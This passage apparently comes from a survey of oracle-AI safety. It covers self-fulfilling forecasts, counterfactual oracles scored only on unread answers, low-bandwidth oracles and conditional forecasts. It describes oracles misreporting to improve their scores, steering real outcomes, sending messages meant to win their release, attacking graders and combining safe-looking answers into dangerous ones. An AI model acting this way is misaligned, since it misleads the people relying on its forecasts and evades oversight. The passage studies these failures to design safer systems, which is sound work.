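| 0 | 0.10 | 0.0900 | 0.0100 | 0.1000 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.1344 | 0.0036 | 0.1380 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.2400 | 0.0100 | 0.2500 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.2100 | 0.0900 | 0.3000 |

The expected loss is 0.1 + 0.4*p* − 0.2*p*², which increases as *p* goes from 0 to 1. An oracle that minimises its loss will therefore report that the bank cannot fail, and the bank will then have a 10% chance of failing. The honest forecast has nearly twice the expected loss.

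Even a slight misreport can lower the oracle's total loss. If the oracle reports 0.24 instead of 0.25, the chance of failure falls to 0.244. The loss from uncertainty drops by about 0.003, while the penalty for misreporting is only 0.000016, because the penalty grows with the square of the error and the drop in loss is roughly proportional to the error.

The false forecast helps this bank, lowering its chance of failure from 25% to 10%, but it could harm a weaker one. If a weaker bank fails with probability 0.3 + 0.6*p*, the self-consistent forecast is 0.75, but the expected loss is 0.3 − 0.2*p*², which is lowest at *p* = 1. The oracle therefore announces certain failure, which raises the chance of failure from 75% to 90%. Squared error rewards the oracle for making the outcome more predictable, regardless of whether the bank survives.

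The best-scoring report isn't always so extreme. Perdomo and colleagues use the example of a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. With one choice of numbers, a forecast of *p* makes the coin land heads with probability 0.6 + 0.2*p*. The self-consistent forecast, which matches the probability it produces, is 0.75. But the loss is lowest at a forecast of 0.83, which makes the coin land heads about 77% of the time.

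### How much a better scoring rule helps

Replacing squared error with another strictly proper scoring rule does not solve the problem. Under a strictly proper rule, the honest report scores better than any other for events the forecast cannot affect, such as rain. But Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that for every such rule, there is a reaction function with exactly one self-consistent forecast under which a different report scores better. Such cases are not rare. If you draw a smooth reaction function at random from a broad class, the probability is zero that the best-scoring report is both self-consistent and strictly inside the range of possible forecasts.

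They also limit how large the misreport can be. Let *L* be the steepest slope of *f*, which is 0.6 for the bank. Under squared error, the best-scoring report *p* for a yes-or-no event differs from the event's actual probability by at most *L* times the distance between *p* and ½. If *L* is less than 1, *p* also differs from the self-consistent forecast by at most *L*/(1 − *L*) times that distance. For the bank, these limits are 0.3 and 0.75, while the actual gaps are 0.1 and 0.25. A forecaster with little influence, such as one whose forecasts few people read, therefore has little to gain by lying.

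For yes-or-no events, a specially designed scoring rule can make the misreport arbitrarily small. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any such rule must penalise errors far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. To keep the bank forecaster's error below 0.01, the rule they construct would penalise a small misreport near ⅔ more than a thousand times as heavily as the same misreport near ½. A model trained on it might learn very little about events with probabilities near ½. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the misreport arbitrarily small, and the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to the forecaster's influence when that influence is small.

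To see how large the errors might be, they simulated 1,000 random worlds with five possible outcomes and a linear reaction function, and 948 of the runs finished in time. They treated each forecast as a point whose coordinates are its five probabilities. The best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities and 0.15 away from the self-consistent forecast. In a quarter of the runs, it was more than 0.138 away from the true probabilities. These results suggest that the misreports aren't limited to one badly chosen example, but the simulated worlds are too simple to show how strongly published forecasts affect real banks or elections.

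### When more than one forecast would come true

Suppose a forecaster never misreports and publishes only self-consistent forecasts. It may still have several to choose from. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether depositors will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. Readers rely on the forecast, and the probability of a run is

*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

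The product is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so each of these forecasts would be correct if the newspaper published it. The AI therefore can't choose between them by accuracy, and its choice determines how likely the run will be.

In Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), the staff of a company argue about what their forecasting machine will do as it gets better at reducing its errors. An intern notices that there may be several forecasts, each of which would come true because the machine made it, so the machine will have to choose among them somehow, even though nobody designed it to make decisions.

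A score can favor the more harmful forecast. Under squared error, honest forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 for a bank run have the same expected loss, 0.09, so the score gives the AI no reason to prefer a probably safe bank to a probably ruined one. If the AI can also misreport, the score favors a run. By reporting that a run is certain, the AI raises its probability to 0.946 and cuts its own expected loss to 0.054. The lowest expected loss it can achieve near the safe end is about 0.078.

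If such a forecaster announced a 0.9 probability of a run for many banks of this kind, runs would follow at about nine in ten of them, and an auditor would find the forecasts well calibrated. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* makes the general point that a history of accuracy seems to count in a forecaster's favor even when its forecasts caused the outcomes they predicted. To discover the problem, the auditor would have to know what would have happened after a forecast of 0.1.

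You might want the AI to choose whichever self-consistent forecast is best for people. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein object that the system would then need to know what is good for people, which is the problem oracles were supposed to avoid. But they also point out that if a forecast says people will take an action and regret it, people can decide not to take it, and the forecast will be wrong. Forecasts that stay true once published should therefore tend to look good to the people who read them. Hudson and Treutlein note an exception for cases where each person does best by joining in, as when investors sell because they expect others to sell. In a bank run, for example, a depositor who stays put while everyone else withdraws may lose everything.

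Their larger fear is that the most predictable worlds may be ones in which people are dead or powerless. An oracle would need far more influence to bring about such a world than a newspaper has over one bank. The worry is more serious if people consult the same oracle about almost everything and it is capable enough to work out the effects of its answers.

### Which kinds of training reward steering

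All this assumes a forecaster that chooses its reports to score well, taking into account how they affect the world. Training might not produce such a forecaster. If developers train a model only on questions whose outcomes are already on record, its reports can't change those outcomes. Reporting a 0% chance of failure for a bank that failed in 2008 can't save the bank, so the model gains nothing by trying to influence events and scores best by reporting honestly.

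The old records used for training contain no cases where people read the model's forecasts, so they don't determine how it will behave once people do. Hudson and Treutlein distinguish two kinds of oracle that would do equally well on those records. A consequence-blind oracle ignores the effects of its own answer when it chooses the answer, while a consequence-aware oracle takes them into account and may use them. Developers can't tell from the training scores which kind they have.

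A consequence-blind oracle has no incentive to steer, but its forecasts can be wrong once people read them. Suppose our first bank would fail with probability 0.1 if no forecast appeared. A consequence-blind oracle that forecasts what would happen without its answer would report 0.1, and publishing that forecast would raise the chance of failure to 0.16. This error may be acceptable in exchange for removing the incentive to steer, because it is predictable and nobody chose it to achieve anything. One way to train an oracle to make such forecasts is to grade only the answers that nobody reads, as with the counterfactual oracle in the next section.

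Hudson and Treutlein think an oracle that ignores all the effects of its predictions is unlikely to arise by default, and they know of no training process that makes it more likely. They are more hopeful about getting honest predictions. A model that reports truthfully only has to estimate the probabilities, while one that maximises its score also has to work out which report would score best. Since this extra step doesn't improve the score on past data, training may favour the simpler, truthful model. This is a reasonable guess about how learning algorithms behave, but they have no experiment to support it.

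An honest model could still publish a forecast that fulfils itself. It might identify a system very like itself in its model of the world, predict what that system will publish, and so reach a self-consistent forecast without comparing it with other forecasts. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* suggests that even this much self-knowledge may be unnecessary, because believing that extremely accurate forecasters exist could be enough.

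### Learning from forecasts that people have read

Most developers want to keep a forecaster up to date, so they retrain it on what happened after its earlier forecasts came out. The training data can then include outcomes that those forecasts influenced, but the learning method determines whether training rewards the forecaster for steering outcomes.

In simple retraining, each new forecast equals the failure rate that followed the last one. For the bank, a first forecast of 0 leads to a failure rate of 0.1. Publishing 0.1 leads to 0.16, then 0.196, then 0.2176, and the forecasts approach 0.25, where the forecast matches the failure rate that follows it. This happens because each update takes the latest outcomes as given and never compares them with the outcomes another forecast would have produced. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss function curves upwards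 smoothly and strongly enough and outcomes don't respond too sharply to the model. Without those conditions, it can fail to converge. In the flood example, a forecast of 0.8 makes the council raise the levee and the flood rate falls to 0.1. The next forecast is therefore 0.1, so the levee stays low and the rate returns to 0.8. The mathematician in Demski's story warns of this kind of endless cycle.

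*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that online learning algorithms lead to performative stability if their regret is low, so stability doesn't require such strict conditions. Regret is how much more loss a learner suffers than the best single model would have on the same data. Oesterheld and colleagues similarly find that a prediction market's forecast ends up close to a self-consistent one if each trader is a small part of the market.

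These methods avoid deliberate steering, but they don't guarantee a good outcome when several forecasts are self-consistent. In the newspaper's case, retraining leads to a forecast of 0.1 if the first forecast is below 0.6 and 0.9 if it is above, so the starting point determines whether the bank is likely to survive. Oesterheld and colleagues still think this could be safer than maximising the score, since the model isn't selecting the outcome for any purpose.

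Selection among models, by contrast, can favor misreporting. Suppose developers test two forecasters, each on a thousand banks like our first one. The honest forecaster reports 0.25 every time and has an average loss of about 0.19. The other reports 0 every time and has an average loss of about 0.10. Developers who keep the model with the lower loss will keep the one that misreports, although nobody rewarded lying and neither model needed to understand its own influence. A model that internally searches for the answer with the best expected score could find the same strategy before being deployed. The later discussion of hidden goals covers whether ordinary training creates such a search.

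A forecaster could also give up some accuracy now to get easier questions later. Hudson and Treutlein call an oracle myopic if it treats each forecast in isolation. A non-myopic oracle that maximised its total accuracy might steer the world so that people kept asking it easy questions, while one that minimised its total error might try to stop people asking questions at all.

### Krueger's experiments

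Krueger and colleagues tested whether learning algorithms take such opportunities. In their first test, a model had to predict two random numbers, each centred on zero, so the best forecast for the current step was zero for both. But a forecast above 0.5 for one of them made the other perfectly predictable on the next step. The model could therefore reduce its later error by making a larger error first.

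Models trained by ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts a model in small steps to reduce its current error, almost never learned to make the bad forecast. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many models side by side and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. With large populations, the models often learned to make the bad forecast, even though performance was still measured by prediction error.

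The second test was a game in which each model played against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered the current reward by half a point and raised the next round's reward by a full point. The models were set to maximise only the current reward, so they should never have cooperated. Selection again produced cooperation. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action, also cooperated without any selection, about 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs.

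The explanation is a statistical mistake. A model that cooperates now usually cooperated in the last round too, so the reward for the earlier move arrives while it is cooperating again, and the running estimate credits that reward to the current move. An algorithm can therefore learn to pursue later benefits even though its designers designed it to count only present ones.

They also built a simulated news service. Showing an article increased a user's interest in its topic and affected whether that type of user came back. In 20 pairs of runs, recommenders trained with selection became accurate faster than those trained without it, but they also changed the audience faster and shifted users' interests further. The extra drift appeared only among models with accuracy above 60%, which suggests that better forecasters may be more prone to it. Since the simulator made some drift inevitable, the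 experiment shows only that selection can increase it. The models were also tiny (the recommender had a single layer), so the size of the effect is a poor guide to what a large language model would do.

Krueger and colleagues tried a remedy they call context swapping. They ran several copies of the environment and moved the models between them, so that a model which made the next step easier usually left the benefit to another model. In both simple tests, this brought the bad behaviour close to its level under ordinary training, although the models still cooperated up to 20% of the time when populations were small and selection was very frequent. Context swapping didn't work in the news simulator, and Krueger and colleagues concluded that systems of that kind need a different remedy.

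## Scoring answers nobody reads, and choosing answers from a short list

Under context swapping, each model could still change events, but the benefit was meant to go to a different model. A more direct remedy is to score an oracle only on answers that nobody read, since those answers can't have changed anything.

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose two oracles meant to stay safe even under their pessimistic assumption that release brings an oracle the largest reward it can get. Switching the oracle off before anyone sees its answer would remove the incentive to seek release, but the oracle would then be useless and have no reason to answer well. Their counterfactual oracle avoids these problems by hiding a few randomly chosen answers and grading only those. Their low-bandwidth oracle must choose its answer from a short list that people have already judged harmless.

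### One question to a counterfactual oracle

Suppose someone wants to know a company's profit for next year, and the designers have set the chance of an erasure at 1%.

1. The asker states the question and names the accounts that will settle it.
2. The oracle produces a number, and the system stores it where nobody can see it.
3. A random device decides whether this is an erasure event.
4. If it isn't (99 times in 100), the system gives the oracle a reward of zero and shuts it down. Only then do people read the number.
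5. If it is, nobody ever reads the number. An automatic system waits for the accounts, compares them with the forecast and pays the oracle according to a proper scoring rule. Then the episode ends.

In step 4, the oracle's reward is final before people open the answer, so a message that persuades them to release the oracle the next day doesn't increase its reward.

If *F* is the profit, *o* the forecast and *S* the scoring rule, the reward is

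*R* = *I*ᴇ × *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *I*ᴇ is 1 in an erasure event and 0 otherwise. The oracle's expected reward is therefore the probability of an erasure multiplied by the average score given an erasure. It can't change the probability, which only scales the rewards up or down. It can't change *F* either, because in an erasure event nobody has seen *o*. With squared error, the average score in an erasure event is

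−(variance of *F* given an erasure) − (*o* − mean of *F* given an erasure)².

In the previous section's bank example, the forecast could lower its loss by changing the uncertainty itself. Here the variance is the same for every forecast, so only the second term can be reduced. That term is zero, and the forecast is best, when *o* equals the expected value of *F* given that nobody reads the answer.

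The argument needs a random device that the oracle can neither influence nor predict. Under squared error, the oracle is penalized when its answer is erased, unless its forecast is perfect, and scores zero when people read the answer. It would therefore have an incentive to use any wording that made erasure less likely. Under a scoring rule with positive rewards, it would have an incentive to make erasure more likely. If the oracle could predict that people would read its answer, it would score zero whatever it said, so it would have no incentive either to lie or to tell the truth. Its answers are useful because it cannot tell in advance which ones will be scored.

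### The 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the design with a small neural network that had one hidden layer of 128 units. They trained it to forecast a company's profit from its name, using 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, the first company earned 25, the second 24, and so on down to zero for the last. If the forecast was published, investors and customers reacted to it, and the company earned 0.7 times what it would have earned with the forecast unseen, plus 0.6 times the forecast.

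Take the company that earns 6 when nobody sees a forecast. If the oracle publishes a forecast of 6, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The self-consistent forecast is 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

The network learned only from erasure events. Its error on unread forecasts fell to zero, so it had learned each company's unread profit exactly. Its error on published forecasts stayed above zero, and more training could not have helped, because the network got no feedback from those cases. Publishing one of these forecasts leads to a profit 30% higher than the forecast. If people ask about all 26 companies equally often, the mean squared error on published forecasts is about 19, with an average unread profit of 12.5.

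The experiment confirms that a learner can find the unread values from erasure events alone, and it shows how large the gap can be when forecasts have a strong effect. It doesn't test safety, because a network that maps 26 inputs to 26 numbers can't plan, and its output couldn't have persuaded anyone.

### Which arrows an erasure removes

In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), Everitt, Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind used causal diagrams to describe the design's incentives. The diagrams have nodes for the agent's decision, events and the reward, with arrows showing what causes what. They prove that, once arrows bringing the agent information it has no use for are removed, an agent can have an incentive to influence an event only if a path of arrows leads from that event to the reward. The agent can act on that incentive only if a path also leads from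 its decision to the event.

An ordinary oracle's answer affects the world, because people read it, and the world affects the oracle's reward, because the grader compares the answer with what happened. Random erasure ensures that these two effects never occur together.

| Situation | Path through the world | Could a changed world raise the reward? | Can the answer change the world? |
|---|---|---|---|
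| Ordinary oracle | answer → world → reward | Yes | Yes |
| Counterfactual oracle, people read the answer | answer → world (reward fixed at 0) | No | Yes |
| Counterfactual oracle, nobody reads the answer | world → reward | Yes | No |

In the first and last rows, another arrow runs directly from the answer to the reward, which is why accuracy still pays.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) shows the same idea in a single diagram with two copies of the world, one actual and one counterfactual. People read the answer only in the actual world, and everything that doesn't depend on the answer is the same in both. The reward depends on the answer and the counterfactual world, and no arrow leads to it from the actual world. Nobody can observe both worlds for the same question, so a real system uses the random erasures to sample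 the counterfactual one.

A diagram can mislead if it omits an arrow. If an engineer peeks at the hidden answers, or a weakness lets an answer interfere with the machine that grades it, the answer can affect the world through a link the designers never drew. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires knowing the diagram first. They also assume a perfectly rational agent that considers only what its decision causes.

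A commenter under *Oracle paper*, Armstrong's forum post about the design, describes an agent that doesn't reason like that. Suppose a very capable oracle believes that many similar oracles exist and tend to decide as it does. If it chooses a dangerous message, its choice is evidence that others have already done the same, and that one of them may be free and about to release it before its episode ends. The choice causes none of this, but it makes the oracle more optimistic about being released. No arrow in the diagram represents this kind of reasoning. The worry is speculative and requires an oracle far more sophisticated than one that simply learns from graded forecasts.

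### Erasing answers only in the model

Koen Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant that avoids the nuisance of losing one answer in a hundred, because it erases answers only inside a model. The system first learns a model of the world from everything it has observed. It then makes a second model that is identical except that people always see a blank screen instead of its answer. It works out which answer would best predict events in this second model and displays that answer in the real world.

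The drawback is that the learning system has to predict how people behave when the screen is blank, and its records contain no blank screens. Holtman points out that real random erasures solve this problem. He calls them exploration, meaning actions a system takes to learn from the results. He suggests that a more sophisticated learner might manage without them by looking at times when people had asked about something else. Investors learn as little about a company's profit from an answer about rainfall as they do from a blank screen. This might work when people consult the oracle casually, but it seems less reliable when they depend on it, because a fund manager who asked for a profit forecast and got nothing may behave differently from one who never asked.

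Holtman also describes a use, warning about future risks, for which the unread forecast is clearly better. People want such warnings to turn out false because somebody acted on them. An oracle scored on whether its published warnings come true has an incentive to word them so that the disaster still happens. A counterfactual oracle forecasts what will go wrong if nobody hears the warning, which is what the people who could prevent it need to know.

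### Too few grades

At an erasure rate of 1%, collecting 1,000 grades takes about 100,000 questions. Raising the rate to 10% cuts this to 10,000, but then people lose one answer in ten. Asking questions in batches doesn't improve the ratio. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow one erasure event to cover many questions, with the scores added together, but the grades then arrive in large, infrequent batches instead of one at a time. Questions that resolve slowly add further delay, because a forecast for 2029 can't be graded until 2029.

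The other 99% of episodes, in which people read the answer, can also do harm if the learning algorithm treats their zero rewards as feedback. Good and terrible forecasts both get zero in these episodes, so they add mostly noise. The easy fix is to skip the learning step for them, as the 26-company experiment did.

Developers can first train the model on old questions with known outcomes and use the erasures only to keep it up to date, which takes far fewer grades than training from scratch. A commenter on Armstrong's *Contest* (2019), which offered $1,000 for good questions to ask the two oracles, suggested "erasure insurance" to compensate people who lose an answer. Since erasures are rare, each user would pay only a small premium.

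The shortage becomes severe when grading one answer requires other answers. Evan Hubinger submitted a scheme in which, after an erasure, a person answers the original question with the oracle's help on sub-questions. An automatic system then scores the oracle by how close its hidden answer was to the person's. Wei Dai worried that the oracle might shape its answers to the sub-questions to make the main answer easier to predict. Rewarding the oracle only when all the sub-answers are erased too would prevent that, but with a 1% erasure rate and three sub-questions, all four answers would be erased only once in a hundred million times. Hubinger suggested making erasures more likely at each level, or giving much larger rewards for the deeper ones. Dai replied that if every sub-answer is erased, people have to do all the work themselves, so the oracle would be predicting what they could have done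 without it.

### Asking a second oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid asking another oracle after an erasure, even though the asker still wants an answer. The original oracle forecasts what will happen if nobody reads its own answer, and if people routinely turn to a replacement, that forecast includes their reaction to the replacement's answer.

The company with an unread profit of 6 shows the effect. Suppose people ask a replacement oracle if the first answer is erased, but never ask a third. The replacement forecasts 6. The original oracle can work out that if its own answer is erased, people will almost certainly read a forecast of 6 and the company will earn 7.8, so it forecasts about 7.8. If people are willing to ask a third oracle, the original forecasts about 8.9. If they always keep asking until they get an answer, the forecast approaches 10.5, the self-consistent one. The erasures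 then make no difference, and if a question has several self-consistent forecasts, the oracles could give a harmful one.

One suggestion under *Oracle paper* was to have the oracle assume that people will ignore all its future answers as well as the current one. The reply was that an oracle expecting *n* questions would then be describing a world with *n* erasures in a row. With three questions and a 1% erasure rate, the chance of that is one in a million, and people in that world would probably be very frustrated and behaving oddly. According to the reply, it would be better to make erasures rarer than to let people ask again. But rarer erasures mean fewer grades. At a rate of 0.1%, collecting 1,000 grades takes a million questions.

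This problem can arise without anyone breaking the rule on purpose. A commenter under Dai's post on counterfactual oracles imagines several groups building their own oracles to forecast the stock market. When one group's answer vanishes, the others' answers are still public, so each oracle learns from outcomes that the others' answers have influenced. The commenter expected the oracles to end up making manipulative predictions. They seem more likely to drift towards self-consistent forecasts such as 10.5, because no oracle is ever scored on an outcome that its own answer affected. If all the groups used the same random device, their answers would vanish together and the problem would go away, but the competitors would have to coordinate.

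### Is it just supervised learning?

Supervised learning trains a model by scoring its answers on examples with known correct outputs, called labels. Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, argues that the counterfactual oracle is a version of this method, in which an erasure event is an occasion that the developers have selected for training. The label comes from the world, without any influence from the model, and the grader only measures the distance between the label and the model's answer.

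On this reading, the design adds two things to ordinary training on old records. The model keeps learning, so it can adapt as the world changes, and the developers choose its training cases at random from the questions people actually ask, after it has answered them. Paul Christiano had recommended the same procedure in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. A model trained only on old questions may fail on new ones that differ in some way nobody noticed. If the model can't predict which of its answers will become training cases, those cases can't differ systematically from the rest, so good performance on one set implies good performance on the other.

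This guarantee covers the answers but not what happens after people read them. The 26-company network gave the same forecast for a company whether or not anyone would read it, and that forecast was right in one case and wrong in the other.

On Dai's reading, the design looks easy and practical to build because developers already know how to do supervised learning. But it also leaves much unsolved, and he calls Armstrong and O'Rourke's description of their oracles as "both safe and useful" wrong or misleading. He worries that an oracle that can't predict people exactly might approximate them with something that has different values, and that the model may perform badly, perhaps dangerously, while it is still adapting to a change in the world.

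Alex Turner objected to the assumption that the grader is secure. The grader is a physical machine, and an oracle clever enough to manipulate people might also manipulate the machine. He wrote that making the grader very hard to attack leaves you "running a system that is looking for ways to hurt you". Dai thought the risk was much smaller if a simple program compared a stored answer with an independent label. Christiano replied that gradient descent doesn't push a model towards attacking the grader, and that the concern is part of the problem of models acquiring goals their developers didn't intend.

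Dai then worked out what goal a safe model would need. A model that minimises the score the grader *computes* would attack the grader if it could. A model that minimises the *actual* distance between its answer and the label would not attack the grader, but it might try to change the label, for example by bankrupting a company whose profit it had forecast as zero. The safe model would minimise the distance while acting as if it had no influence on the label, even when it did. Dai called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent" and wasn't sure that training would produce it. All three models behave identically when they have no opportunity to cheat, so their scores don't distinguish them.

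### An answer about a different world

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, makes a simpler objection. The counterfactual forecast assumes that the asker never learns the answer, which she knows is false even as she asks. If events depend on what she comes to believe, the forecast describes a different world from the one she is in. Heitzig prefers to ask what will happen once somebody has read the answer, and to deal directly with the problem that several answers may be self-consistent.

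Armstrong concedes that the answer might not mean anything real to us because "it's about another world, that we don't inhabit". How much this matters depends on the question. Next month's rainfall is the same whether or not anyone reads the forecast. But the company that would earn 6 if the forecast went unread earns 7.8 when it is read, so the forecast is off by 1.8. An investor who knows how the market reacts could correct the forecast himself, but he would have to keep the result private, because publishing 7.8 would raise the profit to 8.88.

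The asker can also partly shape the world in which nobody reads the answer, by deciding in advance what she will do if it is erased. Armstrong uses this for the research-funding question discussed earlier. The funder commits to picking two research teams at random if the answer is erased, funding both for a year and comparing their work. She then asks the oracle which team would most consistently beat the others. The oracle still forecasts a world in which nobody reads its answer, but that world now includes the experiment she cares about. This works when the answer would mainly change her own decision, but it doesn't help much when the answer would change the behaviour of thousands of investors, who haven't committed to anything.

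### A reward for one episode only

Both designs assume that the oracle pursues only its score on the current question. Without that assumption, the oracle could easily defeat the erasures. A commenter under *Oracle paper* imagined an oracle that answers every question with the same message asking for its release. However common erasures are, someone eventually reads the message, and the oracle then collects the maximum reward. The reply was that the reward is episodic, and the episode ends before anyone reads the message, so release comes too late to count. The commenter asked whether this meant assuming that the AI will cooperate. The answer was that developers choose the reward function, so they can define it to cover a single episode and train the oracle accordingly.

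Defining a reward is easier than making sure that a trained model pursues it. A commenter called Ofer illustrated the difference with an imaginary learning algorithm that checks at the end of each episode whether the model succeeded. It leaves the model unchanged after a success, but after a failure it scrambles all the model's settings and starts again. Although each check looks only at the current episode, running the algorithm for long enough will leave a model that succeeds in every later episode, and making future questions easier is one way to do that. Christiano replied that he wouldn't call such an algorithm episodic, because it effectively selects for total performance. He added that most commonly used algorithms are known to converge, at least roughly, on the best performance within each episode.

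The experiments by Krueger and colleagues fit this exchange, since the trouble came mostly from selection among many copies. So developers who want a single-episode oracle should avoid repeatedly discarding the models with the worst long-run record. Ofer's algorithm is an extreme form of this selection.

Hubinger thinks a model could end up with longer-term goals even under gradient descent, because such goals may be simpler or easier for training to find. Dai argued against this for forecasting. If a model sacrifices accuracy on the current question to help with later ones, the next training step will push it towards accuracy on the current question, and training should eventually remove the behaviour. That seems right for a model that sacrifices accuracy this way during training, but it doesn't cover a model that has long-term goals and no opportunity to act on them until later.

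Hubinger considered stopping copies of an oracle from helping one another by subtracting the other copies' average loss from each copy's own loss, so that no copy could gain from a general improvement. But the amount subtracted doesn't depend on the copy's own answer. Gradient descent responds only to how the loss changes with the answer, so the modified loss produces the same training steps as the original. Training would therefore not favor a model that pursues only its own score over one that pursues every copy's score.

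Many arguments that an oracle won't manipulate anyone rest on the claim that manipulation doesn't earn a high reward. Christiano, generalizing from the discussion of the contest, would prefer arguments about which models a training method will actually find. By that standard, the proof that the best forecast is the value expected if nobody reads the answer shows what the ideal oracle would report, but not whether training will produce that oracle.

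### A short list of answers

People always read the low-bandwidth oracle's answer, but the oracle has to choose it from a list they fixed in advance. In the extreme case, the list contains only "yes" and "no", and it's hard to see how either word could persuade somebody to release a dangerous system. Designers who want more variety can use a longer list and check each answer on it, or they can estimate the length of the shortest message that could do harm and allow only shorter ones, though Armstrong and O'Rourke offer no method for making this estimate.

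The list also forms part of the question. If it contains the names of 50 companies, the question might be which company's shares will do best over the next week. People read the answer, trade on it if they like, and wait for the week to end. The oracle's reward is then

*R* = (50 − *r*)/49,

where *r* is the rank of the company it chose. The best performer earns the oracle 1 and the worst earns it 0. Every question produces a grade, so 1,000 grades take 1,000 questions instead of 100,000.

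The drawback of this efficiency is that the answer can affect its own grade, as it can with an ordinary oracle. The safest questions are those whose answers don't depend on the oracle's output. Armstrong and O'Rourke also accept a larger class of questions, which they call "top answer preserving". They add a blank answer to the list, which means the oracle gives no answer. A question is top answer preserving if the answer that would be best when the oracle gives the blank is still the best when the oracle gives that answer instead.

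Suppose that with the oracle silent, company A's shares would rise 5%, B's 4% and C's 1%.

- If investors' reaction adds half a percentage point to whichever company the oracle names, the condition holds. A rises 5.5% if the oracle names it. If the oracle names B instead, B rises only 4.5% and still loses to A. The forecast has moved the price, but A is the only answer that earns the full reward.
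- If the reaction adds three points, the condition fails. The oracle can name A and be right, or name B, which then rises 7% and beats A. It gets full marks either way, so its score doesn't determine which company receives the investors' money.
- If the reaction adds five points, even C wins when the oracle names it, and the oracle is choosing the winner instead of predicting it.

When the condition holds, the low-bandwidth oracle gives the same answer as a counterfactual oracle, without any erasures. But it is hard to know when the condition holds, because the asker has to estimate how strongly people will react. A good record doesn't help her, since an oracle that can make whichever answer it picks come true would also have a perfect record.

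Where the condition fails, the short list still limits the damage. *Contest* accepts that the oracle's answer may be self-confirming and relies on there being only a few answers available. The oracle can steer events only towards outcomes that one of the listed answers would bring about. This protection is strong if people would be content with any of those outcomes, but weak if one of the answers is a harmless-looking name for a policy that would lead to disaster. People checking the list therefore have to consider what they would do after receiving each answer, as well as whether its wording could manipulate them.

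The list doesn't need an explicit rule for judging answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest that a sufficiently intelligent oracle could infer what its users want and serve goals of the "We'll know it when we see it" kind. This makes the oracle more useful, but, as with the funding panel, it learns to give answers its judges like.

### When safe answers combine

Suppose the designers trust any message of up to 5 bits, which allows 32 answers, but they have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They might number the possibilities with 10 bits and ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. Each oracle chooses from 32 answers that somebody has checked, but together they can produce 32 × 32 = 1,024 unchecked pairs.

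For example, the 1,024 possibilities might be chemical compounds, sorted into 32 groups of 32. The answers "group 17" and "number 4" are each harmless alone, but together they identify a single compound, possibly one that no chemist on the project would have agreed to make.

The two oracles also have a reason to cooperate if neither gets its reward until both have answered. Each could supply half of a message that leads to their release, and both would then get more reward than they could have by answering honestly. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose finishing with one oracle before starting the next. For example, if a test can show that the best compound is in group 17, the designers ask the first oracle for the group, run the test, reward the oracle and shut it down. They then ask the second oracle for the compound's number within the group.

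The same danger applies to a single oracle that answers many questions, if it optimizes for its total reward. It could give a series of answers that are each safe but dangerous together, so an oracle that chooses from a short list also needs a single-episode reward.

The best questions for a low-bandwidth oracle are therefore those that split into small parts, each with its own test. The search for a design by yes-or-no questions, described earlier, is an example, since a verifier checks every answer before the next question. The speed of the process depends on how long each test takes. A 1,000-bit design requires 200 five-bit answers, and grading them one after another takes a little over three hours if a program can grade each in a minute, but 200 years if each grade requires a year-long trial.

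## Forecasts that people will read and act on

When some answers are hidden, people can't use them, and the answers they do read predict what would happen if nobody read them. Two other proposals let people read every answer. In one, the oracle gives a separate forecast for each action the reader might take. In the other, it gives a range of probabilities selected by a fixed rule, so it has no self-consistent forecasts to choose among.

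### One forecast for each action

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient, the chance of dying is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. No forecast matches the chance of dying that results from it. If forecasts are scored by squared error, the best-scoring one is exactly 70%, which does not trigger the extra care and leaves the patient with a 90% chance of dying.

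Conditional forecasts avoid this problem. The doctor asks for the chance of death if she gives the extra care and the chance if she doesn't. Each forecast takes her response as given, so her response can't make it false. The honest answers are 20% with the extra care and 90% without it, so a doctor who reads them will give the care.

Only one of the two forecasts can be checked, because she either gives the care or doesn't. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) notes that an ordinary proper scoring rule therefore doesn't produce truthful answers.

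Suppose action A succeeds 50% of the time and action B 10% of the time. If the forecaster honestly reports 0.5 and 0.1, the reader takes A and the expected squared-error loss is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If it reports 0.05 for A and 0.1 for B, the reader takes B and the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The forecaster has improved its score by cutting the reader's chance of success from 50% to 10%. An auditor would find nothing wrong, because the forecast for B was honest and the forecast for A was never tested.

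In the intensive care unit, the forecaster could falsely report a 95% chance of death with the extra care. The doctor would then withhold the care, and the forecaster's honest 90% forecast of death without it would have an expected loss of 0.09. If the forecaster reported both chances honestly, its expected loss would be 0.16.

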